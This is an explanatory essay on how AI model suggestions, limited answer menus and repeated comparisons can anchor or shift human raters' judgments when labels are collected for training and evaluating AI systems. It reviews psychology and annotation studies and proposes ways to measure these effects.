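Labeling is slow, and a language model can suggest an answer to almost any labeling question within seconds, so a developer may ask raters to review a model's suggestions instead of labeling from scratch. Raters can reject suggestions they dislike, but a rater with no settled opinion may accept one she would never have thought of, and the developer will then record the model's judgment as hers. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, called anchoring, since the 1970s.

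### A price taken from an identification number

In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. They then asked people to estimate the real figure. People gave higher estimates when the wheel showed a higher number, even though they could see that it had stopped by chance.

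Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), applied the same method to preferences. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of chocolates. Each student turned the last two digits of her US Social Security number into a price, so 25 became $25. She said whether she would buy each product at that price, and then named the most she would pay for it. Some answers led to real purchases, under rules that made it best to state the true maximum.

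Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $55.64 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16.09. The correlation between a student's number and the price they offered ranged from about 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. Yet more than 95% of students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

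To explain this, Ariely and colleagues propose that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single one. Suppose a student would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one. A price of $25 is inside both ranges, so her tastes don't determine whether she accepts it. If she accepts it for the ordinary wine, consistency requires her to offer more than $25 for the better one. A classmate with the same tastes and a number ending in 07 might choose $9 and $14. Both students offer more for the better wine, so anyone who saw only one student's prices would think they came from a stable preference. The researchers call this combination of arbitrary prices and consistent rankings "coherent arbitrariness".

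The same thing could happen with scores for AI answers. If a suggestion leads a rater to score the first answer she sees 80 out of 100, she may give a better one 90 and a worse one 70 to stay consistent. Her scores would look orderly, but the developer could trust the ranking more than the numbers themselves.

The students may not have known what a keyboard was worth, so Ariely and colleagues also tested people on something they had just experienced. They had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second tone through headphones and then name the lowest payment for which they would listen to it again, for various lengths of time. Before naming a payment, one group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and the rest considered no price. The 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents, the 50-cent group for 60, and the rest for 44. The researchers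 report that further experience with the tone did not weaken the effect.

### Smaller effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the experiment on products with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used a random number from a computer in place of the identification number. In one version students named the most they would pay, and in two others they named the least they would accept to sell the product. All the experiments included a cordless keyboard:

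| Experiment | People | Average price, lowest fifth of numbers | Average price, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, buying | 55 | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling | 79 | $38.85 | $47.28 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, buying | 78 | $30.70 | $28.31 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling, shorter instructions | 79 | $39.69 | $41.62 |

Across the three new experiments, only 2 of the 18 correlations between number and price were statistically significant, and chance would produce about one. A fourth experiment, in which 108 students priced simple lotteries, found no anchoring. Fudenberg and colleagues still think that anchoring is real but small, because students with the highest numbers asked more for all six products in the first selling experiment. This is weak evidence, because the same students priced every product, so a few people who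 asked a lot for everything could have produced the pattern. Also, in the buying experiment, the students with the highest numbers offered less for five of the six products.

The change of number may explain part of the difference. Fudenberg and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a third of participants thought a figure based on their Social Security number was informative, and another in which 57% thought the experimenter wanted the figure to influence them. They also report that Maniadis and Tufano repeated the experiment with the unpleasant tone and found a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

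Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of prices that people said they would pay or accept. The average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, which means that the anchor accounted for about 7% of the variation in prices. More recent studies tended to find smaller effects. Paying people according to their answers made no clear difference. The type of anchor seemed to matter more:

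| Anchor | Average correlation with the price | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A number that people knew to be random | 0.21 | 23 |
| A fixed number that came without explanation | 0.28 | 20 |
| A number with some relevance to the item, such as a price someone else had paid | 0.42 | 10 |

These groups of studies also differed in other ways, so the type of anchor may not be the whole explanation. But a model's suggestion belongs in the last row, because a rater has reason to think that the model has read the material. The failure of random numbers to influence students in Los Angeles therefore gives developers little reason to expect that a model's suggestions won't influence raters. Following a relevant number can be sensible, though, because the $40 another buyer paid for a keyboard is some evidence of what keyboards are worth.

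### Predicted ratings and people's own ratings

Recommender systems were an early example of a machine's prediction influencing the judgments it was meant to predict. These systems suggest products or programs that a user may like, often with a predicted rating beside each item. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed users these predictions while they rated items, and sometimes altered the predictions. Users tended to rate toward whatever prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate, so it is hard to argue that they were only following good information. But they could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions, so there was presumably a limit to what they would accept without suspicion.

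A rating may be easier to influence if the user only half remembers the item, so Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues studied preferences at the time of consumption in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). They ran three laboratory experiments, two of them on television programs. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues summarize the research by saying that a recommendation can distort people's ratings even after they have consumed the item. They compared ways of displaying predicted ratings and found that graphics reduced the bias more than numbers did, but no display removed it.

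A prediction affects a viewer's rating even when she has just watched the program and ought to know whether she enjoyed it. She may have enjoyed the program as much as she would have without the prediction, then adjusted her score to fit it. Or the prediction may have led her to expect a good program and so to enjoy it more. The difference should matter to a developer who wants to know what she likes, though it may not matter to one who only wants to predict her next rating.

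### Labels that GPT-4 suggested

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) tested the effect of language-model suggestions in a preregistered experiment. They mainly used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and life during COVID-19. People who worked with the communities had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "getting back to normal" and "mistrust or skepticism". Crowdworkers read each excerpt and ticked every theme that applied.

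The experiment involved 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Each person worked under only one condition, and five people annotated each excerpt in every condition:

- The control group saw only the excerpt and the list of themes.
- A second group also saw GPT-4's choices under the excerpt, after the words "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same choices with a note that they came from AI.
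- A fourth group saw a form that already had GPT-4's choices highlighted.

The researchers then counted how many of the model's labels the crowd had also chosen, treating a label as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five people had ticked it. They repeated the calculation with stricter requirements, and reran the second condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

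| People who had to choose a label | GPT-4's labels, crowd saw no suggestions | GPT-4's labels, crowd saw them | Llama's labels, crowd saw them |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The form with highlighted labels, where accepting a suggestion took the least effort, produced the highest rate of unanimous agreement with GPT-4, at 38%. People rated the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they knew an AI had written them.

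Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the change. The crowdworkers failed 11.6% of the questions that checked whether they understood the task, and the rate did not differ significantly between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. People who saw GPT-4's labels also spent longer on each excerpt, an average of 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54 in the control group, although they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the labels were. Those who saw suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task.

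Majority voting probably made the effect on the final labels larger, because it removes independent mistakes but magnifies an influence that all the voters share. If 30% of people would tick a theme on their own, a majority of five people will tick it about 16% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority's chance rises to about 84%.

### A higher score for the same answers

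Developers often test models against labels from people, so Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels using the crowd's labels as the answer key. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the themes in the key and adds few others. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the key from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against the key from people who had seen its suggestions in plain text. The researchers scored the same suggestions both times and changed only the key. Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the key came from people who had seen its suggestions.

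The rise varied widely between themes. GPT-4's score on community organizations' role in health education went from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score on discussion of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. People applied the theme of basing decisions on data to 4 excerpts when they worked alone and to 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions in plain text. It went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to a tie for the second most common. Someone planning a health campaign could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels about what persuades people in New York.

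Using a different model for the suggestions might not solve the problem. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the answer key, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against the labels of people who had worked alone. The two models' labels resembled each other more than either set resembled the crowd's, so an answer key that people produce with help from one model may also favor another.

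### Information or anchoring

The suggestions may have helped people do the task better. Twenty themes are a lot to keep in mind, and people who worked alone often disagreed with each other. Some probably missed a passing remark about statistics that GPT-4 identified. If so, the 15 extra excerpts about data could be corrections, and the control group's labels would be less accurate.

A less favorable explanation is that GPT-4 might define a theme differently from most people, and its suggestions might lead the crowd to adopt its definition. Schroeder and colleagues raise this possibility for the theme of health education, on which GPT-4 and the control group agreed so little. A suggestion can also direct a person's attention. According to one account of anchoring, comparing an item with an anchor brings to mind evidence consistent with the anchor. Someone who sees "family and friends" as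 a suggestion will look for relatives in the excerpt, and may tick the theme because the speaker once mentions her mother. That mention is real evidence, but the person wouldn't have given it the same weight without the suggestion.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by mixing in some labels that GPT-4 had not chosen. If people had accepted those about as often as GPT-4's real choices, the suggestions would have been influencing them regardless of quality. If people had rejected nearly all the wrong labels, they would have been using the suggestions as information. The recommender experiment with inaccurate predictions included such a test, but the theme experiment did not.

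It is also unclear how well the result applies to preference labels. Whether an excerpt mentions a theme depends on the excerpt and the theme's definition, while the choice between two answers depends partly on what the rater values. People may defer to a model about what a theme means but still trust their own judgment about which answer they like. But a contractor judging advice for a stranger may have no firm view. Experts might also resist suggestions more than crowdworkers did, and stronger models have long since replaced GPT-4. Better suggestions could be both more useful and harder to resist, so a stronger model's effect may not be small.

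### Choosing from a menu that the model wrote

A suggestion can change a rater's judgment, but even when it doesn't, a narrow choice of answers can keep her judgment out of the data. Suppose the rater in the sister example already wants the assistant to ask, before it gives advice, whether the sister might be ill or in danger. Answers A and B both go straight to advice. She picks A because it is less bad, and the developer learns only that she preferred A to B.

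The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so her label would be the same whether both answers were excellent or both were terrible. Scoring each answer separately would show that she was dissatisfied, but not which question she wanted the assistant to ask. Asking more raters wouldn't help either, because even if they all wanted that question, their comparisons between A and B couldn't show it.

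This problem is more serious when the model rarely writes the missing kind of answer. If a developer collects 10,000 pairs of answers to prompts like this one, and one answer in 100 asks about danger, about 199 pairs will include such an answer. That is probably enough for a reward model to learn that raters like it. If only one answer in 100,000 asks about danger, the developer would need about 50,000 pairs to expect a single example. Developers can therefore use preference labels to make a model do something more often, but the labels are unlikely to show that people want something the model almost never does.

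Cohere's annotators could rewrite an answer that fell short of the top rating, rather than only choose among the answers offered. This let them add a missing question. But they started from the model's text, and they may have corrected its sentences without considering whether the answer should have taken a different approach.

People seem to rely heavily on the options in front of them even when they are free to ask for something else. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates small interfaces for learning, writing and planning, and adds marks where the user might want a change. Some marks offer alternatives, while others contain a question or an empty slot to fill. Users can also type any request into a prompt box. Twelve people used the program for three tasks each and acted on 139 of the 330 marks they saw. When they expressed a preference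 at a mark, they picked one of the displayed alternatives 79% of the time.

Participants rated 169 of these preferences and said that 63% had occurred to them only when they saw the mark. One participant said they would probably have been satisfied with the original interface if they hadn't seen the alternatives. Kim and colleagues also identified 11 preferences that the program missed and participants never expressed, in one case because the participant was "too lazy" to ask for three tabs to be merged.

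The 79% does not show that the menu changed what people wanted. The figure would be higher still if the system guessed everyone's wishes perfectly, because nobody would need to type anything. People may also have clicked on an acceptable option because it was easier than describing a better one. The study had no group who used the same interfaces without marks, so it can't show how many of the preferences would have appeared anyway. To measure the menu's influence, researchers could offer a calendar to a random half of users and a checklist to the rest, then ask everyone to compare the two a week later. If each group still preferred the one it saw first, the menu would have influenced their preferences as well as limiting their choices.

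An earlier part of the same project suggests how a limited set of options and anchoring can combine. Kim and colleagues asked ten people to examine finished interfaces and say what they would change. They proposed 332 changes, so they were far from satisfied, yet one said that after seeing a finished design, nothing better came to mind. A free-text box lets a rater ask for a third answer, but it can't help much if reading the first two has made other answers hard to imagine.

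### Judging before seeing the model's judgment

The most direct remedy is to have people judge first and show them the model's judgment afterward. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, did this at Duolingo, a language-learning company. Annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and labeled what each implied about the speaker. For example, "My wife is smart" implies that the speaker is an adult. Citing the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, the team had annotators choose their labels before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, along with a random sample of others, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

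Having annotators judge each example before they see the model's label protects their first judgment from it, but Gao and colleagues didn't compare this with showing the label first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The model had also influenced the task before the annotators began. GPT-4o examined examples and proposed patterns, which language experts reviewed and turned into detailed guidelines. The definition of an adult speaker came to include professional, financial and civic responsibilities, and the sentence "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian.

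These may well be improvements, and people made the final decisions. But an annotator who never sees a model's label can still apply a definition that a model helped to write. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Choi and colleagues in which analysts who saw a language model's list of topics produced different lists from analysts who hadn't seen it. A developer who uses a model to draft the rubric for preference labels could have the same problem. As a precaution, the developer could have some experts write criteria before they read the draft, and then compare the two versions.

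The choice of which labels to review can also pull judgments toward the model. If every label is a yes or a no and the reviewer looks only at disagreements with the model, every change she makes will make a label match the model's. Suppose an annotator and a model each label 1,000 sentences, each mislabels 100, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 180 sentences, and the annotator is wrong on 90 of these and the model on the other 90. Suppose the reviewer corrects all 90 of the annotator's mistakes, but also defers to the model on 45 of the 90 sentences where the annotator was right.

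The review raised the number of correct labels from 900 to 945. But the model agrees with 955 of the labels, so it appears to be right 95.5% of the time when the true figure is 90%. The reviewer also never sees the 10 sentences that both the model and the original labels got wrong, which is why a random sample is useful.

Preference labels often have no correct answer, but a developer can still measure how far a model moves a rater by recording her judgment before and after she sees the model's choice and reasons. To find out whether the reasons mattered, the developer could randomly show some raters an argument for answer A and others an equally fluent argument for answer B. If raters moved just as readily toward either answer, they were probably responding to the model having taken a side rather than to its reasons.

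Keeping both judgments requires raters to answer twice, but the suggestions didn't save time in the experiment on themes, so there was no time saving to lose. A more serious drawback follows from coherent arbitrariness. If people treat an earlier answer as a precedent, a rater who first chose B may become anchored to it and defend it against a good argument for A. Her refusal to change would look like a firm preference, even if she had chosen B almost at random.

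Raters comparing two outputs can't judge them before reading what the model wrote, but they can read the user's request first and write down what a good answer should do. The rater in the sister example could note that the assistant ought to ask about danger. Her criteria might still drift as she read the answers, but the developer would have a record of what she wanted beforehand, whichever answer she chose.

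## Do raters' tastes change or settle over repeated comparisons?

A rater may judge hundreds of pairs of answers in a week. By Friday she will probably be faster and more consistent than she was on Monday, and the developer may conclude that her labels have become better measurements. That is true if practice showed her what she had wanted all along, as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis implies. But if people construct their preferences, practice may have given her a habit, and different work would have given her a different one.

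Suppose that raters start out unsure how much kindness should matter relative to usefulness, and the weight they give it varies between 0.4 and 0.9 from one item to the next. One group practices on family quarrels and another on broken appliances, and then both judge the same new set of prompts. If practice reveals a preference the raters already had, both groups should settle near the same average weight, perhaps 0.7. If practice creates the preference, the first group might settle at 0.8 and the second at 0.5. Raters could be equally consistent in both cases, so the developer has to compare the groups' average weights as well as check how consistent the raters became. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) argues that stable preferences are compatible with the idea that people construct them.

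### Practice with unpleasant noises

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, think people construct preferences when a subject is new to them and develop stable ones as they gain experience. To study this process from the beginning, they used annoying noises, which nobody had practice choosing. The noises differed in loudness, length and number of points, and students who collected more points earned more money.

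The first experiment divided 84 students into four groups, which had different kinds of practice over 20 rounds:

- One group only read descriptions of the noises.
- Another read the descriptions and heard the noises.
- A third chose between two noises and heard the one they picked. The choice was easy, because the noises were equally loud and long and one earned fewer points.
- The last group also chose, but had to make real trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for more points.

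Everyone then made the same 45 choices among ten new noises, and finally divided 100 points among the ten to show how much they liked each. The researchers counted how often a choice contradicted these final ratings.

Contradictions became rarer with practice. Among students who had only heard noises at the start, the rate fell from 35% in the first nine choices to 21% in the last nine. It fell significantly in every group except the one that had practiced on hard choices. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that facing trade-offs had already stabilized that group's preferences. But total contradictions over the 45 choices didn't differ significantly in any of their planned comparisons, so the evidence that hard practice works better is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

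Confidence showed the opposite pattern. Students who had practiced on easy choices expressed the strongest preferences afterward, and those who had practiced on hard ones expressed the weakest. The researchers suspect that the first group mistook the ease of the task for knowledge of their own tastes. If raters behave like these students, one who has just finished a batch of easy comparisons may call the next answer "much better" when she would otherwise have called it "slightly better".

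In another experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens drawn from a set of six, and then rated all six. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first half and 49% in the second. Random choices would contradict the ratings about 67% of the time, so the students did only slightly better than chance at first and were still not very consistent by the end.

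Using the final ratings as the standard also creates a problem. If a student's taste drifted steadily and never settled, her last choices would still match her ratings better than her first ones did, because she made them only minutes before rating. The decline in contradictions therefore doesn't prove that anyone's preferences had stabilized. This objection applies less to the comparisons between groups in the noise experiment, since all four groups had the same delay between choosing and rating, but those comparisons produced the weakest results.

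The remaining experiment isolated the effect of choosing. Half of 182 students chose between two products, and the other half only read about them. All then estimated how important each feature was to the average student and gave a range around each estimate. Students who had chosen gave slightly narrower ranges. Hoeffler and Ariely report this difference as marginally significant (*p* = 0.055), but that figure is correct only for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.11. The narrower ranges may reflect confidence about other people's preferences rather than the students' own.

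Hoeffler and Ariely distinguish this kind of settling from acquiring a taste. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones, which changes how they trade sweetness against bitterness. In settling, that trade-off only becomes more definite. The researchers measured consistency, speed and confidence, but they didn't report whether the four groups ended up preferring different noises, which would show whether practice had created the preference.

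### Practice that fails to carry over

Consistency can also depend on the setting in which people practiced. Amir and Levav (2008), in *Choice construction versus preference construction*, studied people who repeatedly chose from sets that included a decoy, an option that makes one of the others look good. Suppose a rater always sees a kind answer, a useful answer, and a clumsier version of the kind one. The kind answer is plainly better than the clumsy version, which gives her an easy reason to pick it, and she may do so every time. If the developer then removes the clumsy answer, she has to weigh kindness against usefulness, perhaps for the first time.

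Amir and Levav's experiments suggest that people who learn to choose in this way stay consistent while the setting stays the same. When the setting changes, they become less consistent than people who practiced on the trade-off directly. The first group had learned a way of solving the choice problem. This fits the finding about overconfident students who practiced on easy choices between noises. It also means that a rater's steady answers on one platform are weak evidence that she would give the same answers on another.

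Surveys about money offer better support for discovery. Ian Bateman and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Design Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to improve the living conditions of farm animals. Each person said yes or no to a price, then to a second price, which was higher after a yes and lower after a no. In surveys of this type, estimates based on the first answer alone often differ from estimates based on both, and people's valuations shift toward the starting price. Bateman and colleagues repeated the procedure for several improvements. As people went on, the discrepancies shrank and the starting price lost its influence.

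This fits poorly with Ariely and colleagues' idea of coherent arbitrariness. If people simply stayed consistent with the first price they saw, its influence should have lasted. But respondents may have been learning both how much they care about the animals and how the survey works, in particular that a second price always follows the first. Someone surprised by a second price may suspect a trick or start to bargain, but by the third improvement she is no longer surprised. Raters presumably go through something similar in their first days on a new interface, so their early inconsistency may come from unfamiliarity with the interface as much as from their values.

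### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In the studies so far, practice made preferences more definite. Other researchers have tested whether a single choice changes them. The American psychologist Jack Brehm had students rate eight household products, choose one of two as a gift, and rate all eight again. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), he reported that the chosen product rose in the second ratings and the rejected one fell, especially when the student had first rated the two about equally. He explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something good, which people can relieve by deciding that it wasn't so good.

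Hundreds of researchers used this rate-choose-rate procedure over the next fifty years. Then Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Is Affected by Preferences* (2010) that it would produce the same result even if nobody's taste changed.

Suppose a student's true rating of a toaster is 5.5 and her true rating of a lamp is 4.5, but because her ratings contain some chance error, she rates both 5 on the first day. The researcher then offers her a choice between the two, and she takes the toaster because she likes it better. When she rates them again, the errors happen to be absent, and she gives 5.5 and 4.5. The chosen item has risen half a point and the rejected one has fallen half a point, which produces a spread of one point even though her taste hasn't changed.

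Testing more students would not remove the effect. Another student may prefer the lamp and choose it, and the spread is again one point in favor of her choice. When the researcher sorts items into "chosen" and "rejected", that sorting captures information about each student's real preference that the first ratings missed. Choices contain errors too, which make the effect smaller but don't remove it. If students pick the item they truly prefer 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.6 points.

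Students in Brehm's comparison group received a product without choosing it, and their ratings did not spread in this way. This doesn't answer the objection, because the product a student is given reveals nothing about her taste.

To correct for this, Chen and Risen had some participants rate the items twice before choosing. A choice can't influence ratings that people have already given, so any spread between the two ratings must come from the sorting. They found a spread in this group too. Researchers can subtract it from the spread in the usual order and treat the remainder as the effect of choosing.

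Another approach is to make sure the choice can't reflect anyone's taste. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told people that the names of two vacation destinations would appear too briefly to read consciously, and asked them to pick one. The researchers actually showed only meaningless symbols, and revealed the names after the choice. People later rated the places they believed they had chosen a little higher. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change in this way.

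Most of the corrected evidence suggests that choosing changes how people rate things. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that had controlled for the artifact, with about 2,200 participants, and found a modest average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The many older experiments without the correction can't show how large the effect is.

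How much this matters for preference labels depends on whether the change spreads to later choices. A rater who picks answer A over answer B may come to like A a little more, but she will probably never see A again. The developer should worry more if choosing A makes her value kindness more in the next hundred items. Simon et al. (2008) raise the possibility that a decision could influence any later one that involves the same qualities. But they note that the little evidence available suggested that constructed preferences tend to stay confined to the matter at hand.

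### Kidney patients, sixty at a time

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the largest recent test with repeated comparisons and AI models, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including how many children depended on them, the years of life they stood to gain, how much they used to drink, and how many violent crimes they had committed. Each session had 60 choices, and people could take part in up to five sessions over about two weeks.

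Six cases came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order and the patients randomly switching sides. In the easiest case, seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the hardest, four facts favored each.

The analysis covers 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Two answers from the same person would differ more often than that. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of her answers will differ about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). People were less consistent on the harder cases, and on cases where the rule fitted to their other answers scored the two patients nearly equally. A fixed preference with random error would produce the same pattern.

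Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate rule to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the weight they gave to the eight facts had changed. They divided people at the median on two measures, how steady their answers to the repeated cases were and how well the rules from different sessions agreed:

| Answers to repeated cases | Rules across sessions | People | Number of factors they relied on |
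|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Few at first, fewer over time |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | More at first, fewer over time |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Many throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Most of all, throughout |

The steadier people tended to simplify. One person might begin by weighing all eight facts and end by looking mainly at years of life and dependent children. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. She may have worked out what matters to her, as Hoeffler and Ariely's account predicts. Or she may have tired of reading eight facts about each of 120 imaginary patients per session and fallen back on the two she noticed first. Either would make her answers faster, simpler and more consistent, so a developer couldn't tell from those changes which explanation is right. But the developer should trust her later labels more under the first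 explanation and her earlier labels more under the second.

The breaks between sessions help a little in checking for tiredness, because a person who is merely tired at the end of a session should recover in a day or two and go back to weighing more facts. But boredom with the whole study could last, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't identify the cause. They want future studies to also ask people for their reasons.

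The study's measure of how far people's weights had shifted adds up the changes between successive sessions, so it can only rise. Its strong correlation with time in the least steady group (*r* = 0.74) is therefore less informative than it looks. A better sign of real change is that rules from sessions further apart agreed less, although this correlation was small (−0.12).

The researchers then trained AI models to predict the answers. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. Some of this difference was unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But in the least steady group, errors also became more common as more questions separated the training answers from the test answers, in three of the four training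 sessions the researchers tried. The error rate would have stayed level if the answers had been equally random from day to day, so something about these people's judgments was changing.

The study can't show whether the questions changed people's answers. Over the two weeks, people may also have read about transplants, talked to a relative or slept badly. To separate the effect of being asked from the effect of time, the researchers would have needed a comparison group who answered far fewer questions. Suppose that people who complete every session change 16% of their answers between the first day and the last. If another group answers only on those two days and also changes 16%, the sessions in between made no difference. If this group changes 10%, the extra questions probably account for the other 6 points. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than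 three sessions, so those who remained may also have been unusually patient or interested in the subject.

### Standards that raters find by grading

The kidney study gave everyone the same eight facts to weigh, but raters of AI answers often have to work out for themselves what to look for, and they may do so only after they have started. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, tested a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. They noticed that people worked out the criteria they needed for grading outputs by grading some, and they called this criteria drift.

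Nine professionals who work with language models used the tool for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, a model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

Participants' criteria drifted in two ways. Some added a criterion when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't thought of. Others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two of them began by requiring every entity to be a proper noun, and marked down any output that didn't comply. After seeing how often the model failed to meet this requirement, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether a model told to leave out hashtags could still list Nike when the tweet said #Nike, said, "I think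 it's hard to know until you see it."

Drift leaves a developer with labels that follow different standards. An output marked bad in the fifth minute might have passed in the thirtieth. Several participants went back and changed their earlier grades, which helps if the later standard is better. To stay consistent with earlier grades, one participant twice marked an output bad without believing it was, which made the labels look stable even though the participant's standard had drifted.

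The later standard may or may not be better. The people who relaxed the rule about proper nouns may have realized that one harmless exception doesn't spoil a list, or they may have become used to a model that couldn't follow instructions. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people closely and didn't set out to measure how often either happened. Researchers could test for the second explanation by showing one group outputs from a model that follows instructions well and another group outputs from a model that doesn't, then having both groups grade the same new outputs. If the second group is more lenient, seeing the worse outputs has lowered its standards.

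An experiment on simpler judgments suggests that people's standards do shift with what they are shown. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues asked people to decide whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots gradually became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. People who kept seeing the usual mix didn't, so the passage of time doesn't explain the change. Warning people and paying them to resist the effect didn't remove it, and something similar happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical.

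Something similar could happen to safety labels. Suppose a developer improves a model until it almost never gives seriously harmful answers. If raters then start to flag mildly tactless answers as harmful, the share they flag might stay the same, and the developer would think the improvement had failed.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs read a request to an AI model and listed what a good answer should contain. They then read three models' answers and revised or added to their lists.

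Some additions corrected the models, as when a dietitian read an answer that recommended a paleo diet for weight loss and added a rule against it. Other additions copied features of the models' answers. The experts had written no criteria about visual layout beforehand, but after reading answers with headings and bullet points, they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in mathematics. One dietitian, for example, wanted a bulleted list of foods under the recommendations. All the groups, including language models that did the same task, moved toward features already in the answers.

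Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, where the criteria fit these particular answers too closely. Both seem possible. A dietitian may never have thought about layout because her patients can ask her questions, and a bulleted list may help someone who reads advice on a screen. But the study had no group that spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing any answers, and some people in such a group might have thought of layout too. A developer can still use the separate lists to see which criteria came from the expert's training and which appeared only after she had read the models' answers.

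### Drift among people who grade for a living

The best measurements of drift among professional raters come from exams. Congdon and McQueen, in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2000), followed 16 raters who scored the writing of more than 8,000 schoolchildren over seven working days. At the end, the raters rescored work from the first day. Ten of the 16 had become significantly harsher or more lenient, despite their training and a shared scoring guide.

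Less is known about the contractors who label data for AI developers. Widely used preference datasets rarely repeat items, so outsiders usually can't check whether the contractors' standards drift.

A few researchers have checked for drift in their own studies. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied a turn of phrase that has become common in papers written with AI. Two experienced reviewers read 1,000 sentences that contained it and marked the ones that annoyed them. To measure drift, the researchers repeated 40 early sentences later in each batch without warning. One reviewer reported that reading so many examples had made her more discerning, or at least changed what she noticed, and the team recalculated its results for each batch separately. They also cite Levari and colleagues as a reason for keeping some older, mostly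 harmless sentences in the set.

In a later set of sentences, the same reviewer gave identical labels to all ten hidden repeats. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since someone who changed her label on a quarter of repeats would still match all ten about once in 18 tries. Both reviewers were also authors of the paper and expected recent sentences to annoy them, so their labels are a poor guide to how contractors with no stake in the result would respond.

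In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report a more worrying drift. Over three rounds of judging answers from several language models, their evaluators relied more and more on surface signs of quality and accepted wrong answers that were fluent and well organized. But the researchers deliberately made the tasks harder and changed the scoring forms between rounds, so the evaluators might have relied on those signs just as much if they had started with the third round.

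### An experiment that could decide

Most of these studies follow only people who answer many questions, so researchers have to guess what those people would have thought if they had answered few. A developer could fill this gap by randomly assigning how much each new rater practices.

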